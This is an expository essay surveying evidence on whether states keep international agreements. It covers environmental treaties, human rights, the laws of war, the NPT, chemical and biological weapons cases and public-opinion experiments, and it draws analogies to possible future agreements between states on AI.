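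Democracies generally join more environmental agreements than other states do, but Böhmelt and Butkutė found that the treaties with the most democratic memberships tended to be soft law. In their model, a treaty with no democratic members has a 64% chance of being hard law, compared with 25% for a treaty whose members are all democracies. They infer that democratic leaders expect more trouble at home if they break an agreement, and so avoid the agreements whose violations would be easiest to detect.

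Other explanations fit these figures too. The data show who belonged to each treaty in 2006, but not who drafted it, so we can't tell whether democracies stayed out of hard treaties or wrote soft ones. Autocracies may also have joined hard treaties freely because nobody at home could enforce them, which would lower the democratic share of the membership even if no democracy had stayed away. Böhmelt and Butkutė stress that they found an association and did not establish a cause.

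If their account is right, democracies owe part of their good record to having made easier promises, much as Downs and colleagues would expect. (Hardness and depth aren't the same, since a treaty can be precise and enforceable and still require little.) A fair comparison of democracies' and autocracies' compliance would use the same treaty, or at least treaties of similar legal force. It also follows that a democracy reveals more about its intentions by accepting a hard text than a soft one.

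### Organised citizens

Courts and legislatures rarely act on a treaty unless somebody pushes them. Simmons makes those people central in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, where oppressed groups press their own claims instead of waiting for foreign governments to rescue them. In her account, a treaty can put an issue on the agenda of a government that would otherwise have ignored it, and support a lawsuit where judges can apply it. It can also persuade people to organise, because an explicit public promise makes their demand look more legitimate and more likely to succeed.

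Whether people organise depends on both motive and means, which one can write as

expected gain from organising = value of the right × chance of winning it

Suppose people in a stable democracy already enjoy most of what the treaty promises. If the rest is worth 2 to them and they have a 90% chance of winning it, their expected gain is 1.8. In a closed autocracy the right might be worth 9, but with a 10% chance of success the expected gain is only 0.9. In a country between the two, a right worth 6 and a 50% chance of success give an expected gain of 3. This matches Simmons's finding that improvements after ratification were largest in partly democratic countries and those whose regimes had been changing, where citizens had something to gain and some freedom to demand it.

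The argument can also apply to a stable democracy that neglects a particular right. Japan had long been democratic by the 1980s, but women still had much to gain at work. Simmons describes how women's organisations used the convention on discrimination against women to press for change. Japan passed an equal employment law in 1985, shortly before ratifying the convention. The law only asked employers to make an effort to treat women equally in hiring and promotion, and the legislature did not prohibit discrimination in either until 1997.

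Von Stein contrasts her results on child labour with Simmons's claim that treaties matter most where political institutions have been unstable, but the two may conflict less than they seem to. A democracy with many working children resembles Japan in the 1980s, because people have the means to press for change and a good deal left to win. Child labour fits the argument less well in another respect, because children can't organise for themselves. Unions and charities have to care enough to act for them, so the motive in the formula is theirs rather than the victims'.

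A more serious objection is that countries becoming democratic often ratify a batch of treaties, release prisoners and reform their courts within a few years. The transition could cause all of these changes, and rights would then have improved without the treaties. Simmons tried to address this by using factors that should affect ratification but not rights directly, such as how difficult the ratification procedure is. That factor may not meet the condition, because a constitution that makes ratification difficult often restrains the executive in other ways that could protect rights. Chaudoin and colleagues' placebo tests, in which standard corrections failed to remove false effects, are another reason for caution.

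Simmons also examined several treaties and many rights, and divided countries by type of regime. Each extra comparison is another chance for a pattern to appear by luck. The case histories help with this problem because they can show that campaigners cited the treaty and that officials responded, but they can't show how often this happens, since researchers tend to pick cases in which something happened.

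Simmons accepts that texts without legal force can raise expectations in a similar way. The standard example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a non-binding declaration in which 35 states, including the Soviet Union, promised among other things to respect human rights. The next year, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to record Soviet violations of it, and similar groups appeared elsewhere in the Soviet bloc. The dissidents had a strong motive and a text their government had signed, but no independent court to hear their complaints. Soviet authorities imprisoned or exiled many of the Moscow group's members, and those who remained disbanded it in 1982.

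## Security treaties: the laws of war and arms control

When the Soviet government broke its Helsinki promises on human rights, it harmed its own citizens. A state that breaks an arms agreement or kills prisoners of war harms another state, which then has a reason to watch for breaches and often the means to retaliate. An agreement between rivals on frontier AI would be similar, because a government that secretly trained a more powerful model than the agreement allowed could gain a military or economic lead over the governments that kept to it.

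A state could also breach an AI agreement in secret, and AI has civilian uses. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, give both as reasons why nuclear weapons work is hard to detect. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a laboratory equipped to make vaccines can grow germs for weapons. A data centre that runs chatbots could train a prohibited model. Compliance with the laws of war is usually easier to monitor, because an army tends to know when the enemy has shelled its hospitals.

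### Conduct in war from 1899 to 1991

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied whether states that ratify the laws of war fight differently. He published results in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and gave a fuller account in draft book chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, a seminar series at New York University. These chapters cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991.

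Morrow divided each war into pairs of opponents that fought each other, and examined each side's conduct toward the other separately. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case, and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another. He did this for nine subjects: aerial bombing, armistices, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, declarations of war and the wounded.

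Morrow's team rated the severity and frequency of violations in each case, and combined the two ratings into four levels. Of the 947 cases with usable evidence, 41% showed full compliance and 32% high compliance, meaning that violations were minor or infrequent. Another 21% showed low compliance, with frequent major violations, and in 6% the state ignored the rule altogether. Because the historical record is patchy, Morrow repeated the analysis giving more weight to well-documented cases, and then without the cases where he had to assume how one side behaved, and found that the main patterns were much the same.

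Compliance depended more on the subject of the rule than on anything else Morrow measured. States complied best with rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with rules on the treatment of civilians. His explanation is that any armed soldier can shoot a civilian, but soldiers can't use poison gas unless their commanders supply it. When individuals can break a rule on their own, a government that wants to comply may still fail, and its enemy can't easily tell whether a violation was indiscipline or policy.

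### Ratification by one side and by both

In a simple comparison, states that had ratified the relevant treaty behaved almost the same as those that hadn't. Once Morrow controlled for the subject, the enemy's conduct and other factors, ratification was associated with better behavior, but mainly among democracies. A non-democracy's own ratification made little difference. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of any group.

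Aerial bombing accounts for part of that last result. No treaty on it was ever in force, and democracies, above all the United States, carried out most of the major bombing campaigns. Leaving out bombing removes about a third of the extra violations by democracies that hadn't ratified. The remaining violations suggest that democracies' restraint depends on having accepted a specific legal duty rather than on general moral principle. Morrow thinks this could be because voters punish leaders who break public commitments, or because democratic governments are used to obeying law.

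Neither explanation rules out screening. Morrow corrected statistically for each side's influence on the other's conduct, but not for hidden reasons for ratifying. A democracy may stay out of a treaty because it already plans to use the methods the treaty prohibits. Morrow sees ratification partly as a screen. In his model, a government that wants its soldiers to commit atrocities has a reason not to ratify, because ratifying would lead them to expect a restrained war. He also found that non-democracies that attached reservations to a treaty committed somewhat more violations than those that accepted it whole, while reservations by democracies did not predict more violations.

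When both sides had ratified, each responded more strongly to the other's conduct. Morrow estimates that reciprocity was 28% to 162% stronger than in other cases. The treaty defines what counts as a violation and leads both sides to expect retaliation for one, so the threat of retaliation deters more effectively. On subjects where commanders control whether violations happen, such as gas and war at sea, both sides complied fully in 57% of pairs if both had ratified, compared with 37% if neither had. (The second figure includes aerial bombing, which had no treaty to ratify, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.)

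Stronger reciprocity also means conduct deteriorates faster once one side commits serious violations. Pairs of states in which only one side had ratified had the worst combined compliance records and the weakest reciprocity. A forecaster therefore needs to know who else has ratified and how they are likely to behave.

States rarely obeyed the laws of war while their enemy ignored them. Morrow searched for exceptions and found that in most of them the complying side lacked the aircraft or ships to retaliate. A state seemed to choose restraint in only seven cases, all concerning the treatment of wounded soldiers.

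Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the book that grew out of these chapters, describes Morrow's starkest example. In the Second World War, about 4% of the western prisoners held by Germany died, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners, or more than three million people. Germany and the western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, while the Soviet Union hadn't. Nazi racial ideology could explain the contrast at least as well as Morrow's theory does. Germany was fighting a war of extermination in the east, and it is hard to believe that Soviet ratification would have saved most of those prisoners.

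Morrow's model also predicts that a state that expects to gain from breaking the rules will do so at the start of the war, because waiting only postpones the gain. A first violation late in the war is more likely to come from the winning side, because one more victory may end the war, which makes an advantage in the next battle worth more, and a defeated enemy can't retaliate. Chilton reports that Morrow's evidence supported these predictions. If the same logic applies to AI, the threat of retaliation would be weakest when one country believed it was about to gain a decisive lead.

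Chilton doubts that ratification will be as informative in future wars. Nearly every state has now joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, many of them decades ago, so membership is weak evidence of what a current government intends. He also notes that pressing reluctant states to ratify makes ratification less informative.

### Statistics on the non-proliferation treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons. All other members are prohibited from acquiring them and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn, and according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Most members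 probably never wanted a bomb, however, so this record could be largely due to screening, meaning that the states that joined would have complied anyway.

Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied which states join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and when. Way presented the work at a McGill University workshop, *Leaders and laggards* (2004), and both returned to it at a Stanford CISAC seminar, *Paper Tigers or Barriers to Proliferation* (2010), on what the timing of membership shows about whether the treaty works. If the treaty had no force, a government that wanted nuclear weapons could join as readily as any other. So if governments with security reasons to want a bomb hold back, they presumably expect membership to restrict them.

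Studying when states join a treaty avoids having to guess what members would have done outside it, but can't measure how much the treaty changes their behaviour. If threatened states join later, the treaty can probably constrain its members. But the early members are then also the states with the least need for a bomb, so comparing members with non-members would exaggerate the treaty's effect.

Researchers who compared NPT members with non-members have disagreed. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 such studies linked membership with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Nuclear programmes are few and secret, so changing the start date assigned to one or two can change a study's result.

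Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Like Simmons and Hopkins on the IMF, they paired members with non-members that had similar circumstances and a similar likelihood of joining. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. According to CSIS, unmeasured causes would need to have quite large effects to reverse the finding.

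This is probably the best statistical evidence that the treaty constrains states. Its weakness is that governments hide the most important variable, whether they want nuclear weapons, so two states that match on paper may have quite different intentions. The estimate is too high if states that secretly want a bomb tend to stay out of the treaty, and could be too low if they tend to join for cover. However, members also have more reason to conceal a weapons programme, and undetected programmes count as compliance.

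### Armed groups that gave up landmines

Some rebel groups make similar promises. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines, but only states can join it. Geneva Call, a non-governmental organisation, therefore asks armed groups to sign a parallel pledge and accept monitoring. In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues examined the effects of both promises in countries where Geneva Call was active between 2000 and 2009.

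In a simple comparison, governments that had joined the treaty used mines less than those that hadn't, while armed groups that had signed the pledge behaved no differently from other groups. Gleditsch and colleagues then modeled signing and mine use together to allow for hidden causes that affect both, as von Stein did for the IMF. In that analysis, the pledge reduced mine use by armed groups, but the treaty had no statistically significant effect on governments.

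The pledge's effect was probably hidden at first because the groups that signed were already more inclined to use mines. Geneva Call mostly approaches groups that have used them, which is an example of the negative screening described earlier. Gleditsch and colleagues suggest that armed groups may keep the pledge because it offers a rare chance of international recognition, or because they are especially vulnerable to monitoring.

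The corrected result for governments doesn't show that the treaty failed, because the data are too limited to show whether it worked. Correcting for selection reduced the estimated effect only from 0.65 to 0.55 on the model's scale, but nearly doubled its margin of error. The measure of mine use also includes remote-controlled bombs, which the treaty permits. At least one signatory, the main rebel movement in southern Sudan, had already stopped using mines before it signed in 2001. Sudan's government joined the treaty two years later.

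### Soviet germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed on the first day and became one of three governments that keep the treaty's records. Signing earned the Soviet Union credit for disarmament, and the treaty bound the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, not to resume its program. The Soviet Union violated the treaty, and some of its officials seem to have believed that the United States would too.

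After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on weaponising anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government publicly raised its suspicions the next year but couldn't prove them, and some American scientists found the official story plausible. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

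The Soviet Union faced almost no penalty for the breach. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, apparently because they didn't want a public dispute to endanger his reforms and other arms talks. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, that the programme had existed. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with both countries, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

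### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had promised it nuclear power reactors. Members have 18 months to conclude an inspection agreement, but North Korea took more than six years. That delay was better evidence of its intentions than its decision to join.

When inspectors arrived in 1992, North Korea told them it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

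Inspectors had found the discrepancy within months, but the response included rewards for North Korea. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it agreed to stay in the treaty and freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. It has been under heavy United Nations sanctions for most of the time since.

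Peh and Park argue that the treaty worked. Neither the NPT nor the IAEA can punish anyone, but inspectors exposed North Korea's breach, which allowed other governments to act. In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors missed a secret programme before 1991. This is a fair defence of the inspectors, but a 1985 forecast that North Korea would comply would still have been wrong. Peh and Park also treat joining as a form of screening, because members accept burdens that states such as India have refused, but North Korea shows that a determined government may accept those burdens and cheat anyway.

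### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad and threatened air strikes. Within weeks, under a plan negotiated by the United States and Russia, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections. Assad joined to avoid being bombed, not because he had come to accept the ban.

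Syria then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 it had handed over the last of them for destruction. This large change in behaviour probably wouldn't have happened without the threat. But the declaration was incomplete, and government forces went on using chemical weapons. International investigators held them responsible for several chlorine attacks and a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people.

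The investigators relied on samples, munition fragments, witnesses and flight records because regular inspections mainly covered what Syria had declared. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 and, with Britain and France, struck other sites in 2018. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council and blocked the renewal of one investigation. In 2021, the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

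Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to help find the remaining weapons. The work was unfinished in February 2026, when the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, called for foreign help in destroying those weapons.

### A test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The United States and China signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. *Leading by Norms?*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes how states without nuclear weapons had pressed for limits on testing since India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt in 1954. The United States also gave up fairly little by signing, because it had carried out more than 1,000 tests and could maintain its arsenal with computer simulations and laboratory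 experiments. China gave up more, as it had carried out only 45 tests.

The United States and China have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but neither has ratified it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China appears to be waiting for the United States to ratify first. The treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. As of 2026, nine have not, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The prospects are poor, and RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, sees almost no willingness among the leading powers to accept commitments that would constrain them.

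Yet the last announced American test was in 1992 and the last Chinese one in July 1996. Both countries still have the Article 18 duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but that duty is probably not the main reason for their restraint. Each knows that if it tests, others will probably follow. A worldwide sensor network, built for the treaty even though the treaty isn't in force, would also detect any sizeable explosion.

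Very small nuclear explosions are harder to detect, and Chinese and American restraint is now in doubt. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, American officials have alleged that China carried out a secret test in 2020, and President Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis". If the allegation is true, China broke its promise and nobody could prove it for years, but even a false allegation could end 30 years of restraint.

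### Torture by a democracy

The United States, which ratified the Convention Against Torture in 1994, is the most prominent recent example of a democracy breaking such a promise. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) held at least 119 people in secret prisons. Its interrogators subjected dozens of them to methods such as prolonged sleep deprivation and waterboarding, which simulates drowning. US soldiers also abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

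In 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. Officials could then say they were complying with the convention, and the government did not openly reject it. This use of ambiguity was less innocent than most of those Chayes and Chayes had in mind, and it shows how a government that takes law seriously may reinterpret it.

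Americans exposed the abuses. A soldier reported the mistreatment of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, American journalists published the photographs in 2004, and others later revealed the secret prisons. Congress restricted interrogation methods in 2005. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the Geneva Conventions' minimum standards applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda, and President Obama ended the CIA programme in January 2009. Courts convicted several low-ranking soldiers, but no senior official was charged.

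Domestic enforcement therefore worked slowly and only in part. It stopped the practice after about seven years, but the prospect of enforcement had not deterred the government from starting. The statistics on democratic members of the torture convention are averages, and even a democracy with strong courts can depart from them when it feels threatened and its victims are foreigners in secret custody.

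### Why some promises held

| Promise | Outside checks | Attraction of cheating | How the breach came out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, germ weapons | None | A weapon its rivals had given up | A leak, then a defector | Almost none |
| North Korea, nuclear weapons | Inspections from 1992 | Protection for the regime | Plutonium samples | Sanctions, after an initial reward |
| Syria, chemical weapons | Inspections of declared stocks | Use against rebels | Investigations of attacks | Air strikes, loss of vote |
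| United States and China, nuclear tests | Worldwide sensors | Small for the US, larger for China | No confirmed breach | None so far |
| United States, torture | Reports to a UN committee | Hoped-for intelligence | A soldier and the press | New laws, few convictions |

Inspection helped, but it was not enough alone. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, suggests that an agreement's viability may depend on whether others can detect a serious violation, whether they detect it in time and how they respond. The germ weapons treaty failed on all three counts. In North Korea, inspectors detected the breach early, but other governments could not agree on a response strong enough to stop it. Syria gave up most of its stockpile because the threat of military force backed the inspections, but it kept the part inspectors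 couldn't find.

What a state gains by cheating explains much of the rest. Another nuclear test would have taught American scientists relatively little, while North Korea's leaders seem to have regarded a bomb as essential to their survival. In terms of the earlier model, North Korea stood to lose at least as much by complying as it would from any penalty other states were willing to impose. China's restraint, if real, is more impressive than America's because China had more to learn from testing.

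In the cases of clear violation, the victims also had little ability to respond in kind. Syrian rebels had no comparable chemical arsenal, and the United States had destroyed its germ weapons and did not want to rebuild them. Al-Qaeda followed no rules on prisoners that it could threaten to abandon. By contrast, either nuclear power can respond to the other's test with one of its own. This agrees with Morrow's findings on reciprocity and suggests that a promise between two countries with comparable AI industries would be more reliable than a promise by the leading country to one far behind.

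Several of the breaches ended, or at least became public, when power changed hands. Yeltsin admitted to the germ weapons, Obama closed the CIA programme, and Syria's new rulers invited inspectors in. Nuclear programmes provide similar examples. Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, notes that Brazil and Argentina gave up theirs after moving to civilian rule, and that South Africa gave up its weapons and joined the NPT. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined, so its membership confirmed a decision its leaders had already made.

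New leaders can also want to escape a promise their predecessors made. CSIS describes a government that comes to power with nuclear ambitions and regrets its country's membership of the NPT. It may stay in anyway, because expelling inspectors would reveal its plans and invite sanctions or an attack. If the treaty had no inspectors, such a government would have much less reason to keep the promise.

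### The limits of notorious cases

Four of these five cases are well known because something went wrong, so they are no guide to how often signatories cheat. The NPT has about 190 members, and William & Mary's *Professor Kaplow Publishes New Book* describes compliance with the treaty as high. Most of those states never attracted attention, and a forecaster who judged a typical member by North Korea would be far too pessimistic.

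Counting scandals also makes treaties with inspections look worse than they are. As with reports on torture, closer monitoring can uncover more violations even where fewer occur.

A handful of failures can't establish what causes states to break their promises. Cheating may have been just as valuable to states that complied as it was to North Korea, and finding out would require studying those states too. The cases do show that a government can sign in bad faith, that inspectors can catch it quickly, and that other states may do little even then. But they can't include violations that nobody has discovered. If no spores had escaped at Sverdlovsk and nobody had defected, the Soviet Union might still count as a country that kept the Biological Weapons Convention.

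## Experiments on how people and firms respond to treaty commitments

Studies that compare a treaty's members with non-members can never fully rule out selection bias. Researchers can't randomly assign treaties to states, but they can randomly choose which people learn that a policy would break one. If only half of a large sample, chosen at random, reads about the treaty, the two halves should be alike on average in every other way, so any sizeable difference in their answers comes from the information.

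Chilton and Tingley, who argued for such experiments in 2013, add that the experiments work even when nearly every state has joined a treaty. The drawback is that they usually measure only opinions. Voters have to care that a government is breaking a promise before they will hold the government to it, and most of these experiments test only whether voters care.

### Telling people about a treaty

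Michael Tomz ran one of the first experiments of this kind in 2008. Putnam and Shapiro report in *International Law and Voter Preferences* (2017) that he found American voters more likely to oppose their government's policies when told the policies were inconsistent with international law. Tomz also tested British members of parliament.

Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, chose a harder test, because many people already have firm views on torture. In the first of two surveys, 2,817 Americans read a short scenario in which officials wanted to interrogate captured fighters using severely painful methods. Half also read that this would violate international law and treaties the United States had signed, and their support for torture was about 6 percentage points lower. In the second survey, of 6,101 people, a precisely worded ban reduced support by 8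 points, and a ban that gave more authority to an outside body reduced it by 5.

Telling people that a practice breaks a treaty may also remind them that it is cruel. Adam Chilton tried to separate these effects in a 2014 experiment on attitudes to solitary confinement in American prisons, with 1,859 people recruited online. One group read that critics thought the practice violated prisoners' human rights, another that it violated human rights treaties the United States had signed, and a third read neither argument. Mentioning the treaties raised support for reform by 4 points, while the general appeal to human rights made no difference.

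Effects of this size are typical. Chilton and Linos, in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, reviewed the American studies and found shifts of 4 to 20 points toward compliance, often 6 to 8. Chaudoin (2012) asked respondents to judge a president's decision on import barriers after reading arguments for and against the barriers. Disapproval of the barriers rose by about 10 points when the opposing argument was that they broke trade agreements, but only among people without firm views on trade.

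The result on torture has not always held up. When Chilton and Mila Versteeg repeated Wallace's design with 2,159 Americans, the effect was 2 points and could easily have been due to chance. Telling people that torture violated the US Constitution had no detectable effect either. One explanation is that many respondents already knew torture was illegal. If so, experiments on familiar treaties usually understate how much the law matters to people. *Breaking Bad?* also reports that survey questions asking Americans whether they favour a war crime weaken their understanding of what the law requires.

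### Results outside the United States

Researchers have run far fewer of these experiments elsewhere, and the results vary more. The table lists the main ones Chilton and Linos collected. A plus sign means people moved toward what international law or the United Nations called for.

| Country | Subject | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Women's rights reforms proposed by the UN | +11 |
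| India | Repression of an opposition group | +8 |
| India | Limits on refugees | +5 |
| Australia | Limits on refugees | +3 (not significant) |
| Argentina | Repression of an opposition group | 0 |
| Israel | Repression of an opposition group | −4 |
| Turkey | Returning refugees | −6 |

*A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law* (Cope and Crabtree 2020) reports the Turkish result, based on 1,335 face-to-face interviews in 2017. Turkey hosted more refugees than any other country, and the backlash was concentrated among less educated supporters of the ruling party. Chilton and Linos observe that backlash appears where international law is already politically contested and popular nationalist leaders oppose it. An AI treaty could become contested in the same way if a leader persuaded voters that foreigners had designed it to hold their country back.

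None of these countries is a closed autocracy. Research on such regimes suggests that leaders there can also face punishment for going back on their word, but from senior ruling-party figures who can remove them. A survey of the general public would not measure this.

### Whether people care about the signature itself

Chilton also asked respondents in the prison study follow-up questions to find out why the treaty had changed their minds. He found no evidence that it made them care more about honouring commitments or think solitary confinement more immoral. But it did make them more likely to think that American practice fell short of international standards.

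A standard that a government never signed might move public opinion about as much as one it did sign. Katerina Linos told Americans that the United Nations recommended universal health insurance or paid maternity leave. These recommendations are not binding, yet they moved opinion by at least 10 points more than the advice of American experts did. This is encouraging for non-binding declarations, but it also means that when opinion shifts after a government signs, the signature may have had little effect.

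Activists seem to value legally binding agreements. In an experiment with 243 experienced staff of non-governmental organisations, respondents expected their work to be harder without the binding International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights than without the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Their main reason was that it would be harder to bring lawsuits and hold governments to account.

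People also respond to what the other side has promised. In another of Chilton's experiments, 1,813 Americans read about a president who continued to bomb rebels sheltering among civilians because stopping would probably mean losing an ally. Telling them that this broke international law and treaties moved opinion against the bombing by 12 points. Adding that the bombing was immoral had no further effect, but adding that the rebels had committed themselves to international law increased the shift to 16 points. This fits Morrow's finding that the laws of war restrain armies most when both sides have accepted them.

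### When another country breaks the rules

A state that breaks a treaty may also face a stronger response from other countries if their voters press for one. In a study of climate policy by Dustin Tingley and Tomz, which surveyed 708 Americans, support for trade sanctions against a polluting country was 14 points higher if the country had broken a treaty it had signed. Here the signature did matter, because it increased support for punishing the same pollution.

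In September 2007, Putnam and Shapiro asked 2,724 Americans about punishing Myanmar for its use of forced labour. Learning that the practice violated international law increased support for punishment, but not when punishment would harm American strategic interests or when respondents had read about especially brutal abuses, which were apparently reason enough to punish. Learning this also did not make respondents more willing to boycott goods from Myanmar themselves.

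A larger experiment in 2019 tested how people judge foreign forces in a civil war. About 2,000 people in each of France, the United Kingdom and the United States read about an unnamed government fighting rebels. The researchers randomly described each side as "following" or "violating" international laws on how to fight. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was 0.55 to 0.60 for forces that followed the law and 0.35 to 0.40 for those that violated it. The opposing side's conduct made no detectable difference, which is surprising given how much reciprocity matters to the armies themselves.

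Support for action changed less than approval did. On a seven-point scale from sanctions to aid, Americans' average answer about the foreign government rose from 4.5 to 5.0 if it obeyed the law. In Britain, the share willing to send troops to help that government rose from 12% to 16%. The large difference in approval may also partly reflect disgust. People who read that an army breaks the laws of war probably imagine dead civilians, which they would not do if they read about a secret breach of a computing limit.

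A reputation for breaking promises seems to be fairly specific to the subject of the broken promise. In a study of American and South Korean opinion, Americans who learned that South Korea had broken a commitment expected it to break similar ones, but they were less suspicious of its commitments on less closely related subjects. A government that broke an AI agreement might therefore lose credibility for its next promise on AI but little for its promises on trade.

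### Firms that sold anonymous companies

In an experiment that did measure conduct, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman studied firms that set up companies for clients. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, has a standard that these firms should establish who their customers are, because criminals use companies with hidden owners to launder money. The standard is not a treaty, but most governments have promised to apply it.

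*Global Shell Games* (2012) reports an experiment in which researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens asked for proper identification more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. One likely reason is that rich governments had spent years threatening the havens with blacklists, while hardly anybody could threaten the United States.

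The wording of the emails also varied at random. Some mentioned the international standard, and some of these also mentioned penalties for ignoring it. Neither message made firms more likely to ask for identification. When the supposed client offered to pay extra for secrecy, firms asked for identification much less often. Ignorance of the rule was therefore not the main problem, and publicising it would probably have achieved little.

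Governments often promise things that only companies can deliver. Whether American firms complied with the standard on company ownership depended on what American law required of them, whether anyone checked and how much a customer would pay. A forecaster who looked only at the United States' role in helping to write the standard would have expected them to do well. Opinion surveys can't detect this kind of failure, because voters rarely hear about it.

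AI agreements have the same weakness, but how much depends on what the state promises. Few companies train frontier models, so a regulator can watch them far more easily than thousands of small firms. A rule requiring data-centre operators to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power would be much closer to the rule Findley and his colleagues tested, and some customers would have good reason to pay extra to avoid being identified.

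### Public opinion on AI agreements

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between paired hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had a randomly assigned goal (safety or innovation), regulator (governments or technology companies) and level (national or international).

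Respondents in every country supported regulating AI. Overall, they chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, although in China the difference could have been due to chance. The overall preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large. It was absent in the two countries where an AI agreement would matter most, as Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in policing or the workplace.

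*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey on military AI of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents were not categorically opposed to it, and those who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use, which surprised the researchers. Worry about AI can therefore make people want safety rules at home without making them want their own army to limit its use of AI.

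Neither study measures how people react when their government breaks an AI agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals also didn't vary in whether rival countries had signed or whether anyone could verify compliance. The closest evidence on those points, from Chilton's bombing scenario and Wallace's finding on outside bodies, suggests that people would care somewhat more about a promise if a rival had also made it or if an outside body had authority over it.

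### Whether a leader would hesitate

A 6-point shift matters most when opinion is evenly divided. If 53% of voters supported a policy that breaks an agreement, and all of them learned about the breach, a 6-point drop would end the policy's majority. But experimenters tell everyone in the treatment group about the treaty, and real news reaches fewer people. If only a third of voters heard, support would fall by 2 points, to 51%. If one in ten of those who changed their minds also changed their vote, the government would lose 0.2% of the vote, a loss that would matter only in a very close election.

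*Strategies of Contestation* tested how people react to different government responses to accusations of breaking rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons. Governments could soften the backlash and even turn the accusation to their advantage, although their supporters' foreign policy preferences limited which responses worked. Most of the other experiments don't include a government response, so they probably overstate the damage from such accusations.

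Politicians may have their own objections to breaking treaties. In one study, German members of parliament considered an economic plan that would reduce unemployment but violate treaties Germany had signed. The violation mattered most to members who already regarded international law as legitimate, and they came from across the parties. Compliance may therefore depend as much on who holds office as on what voters think.

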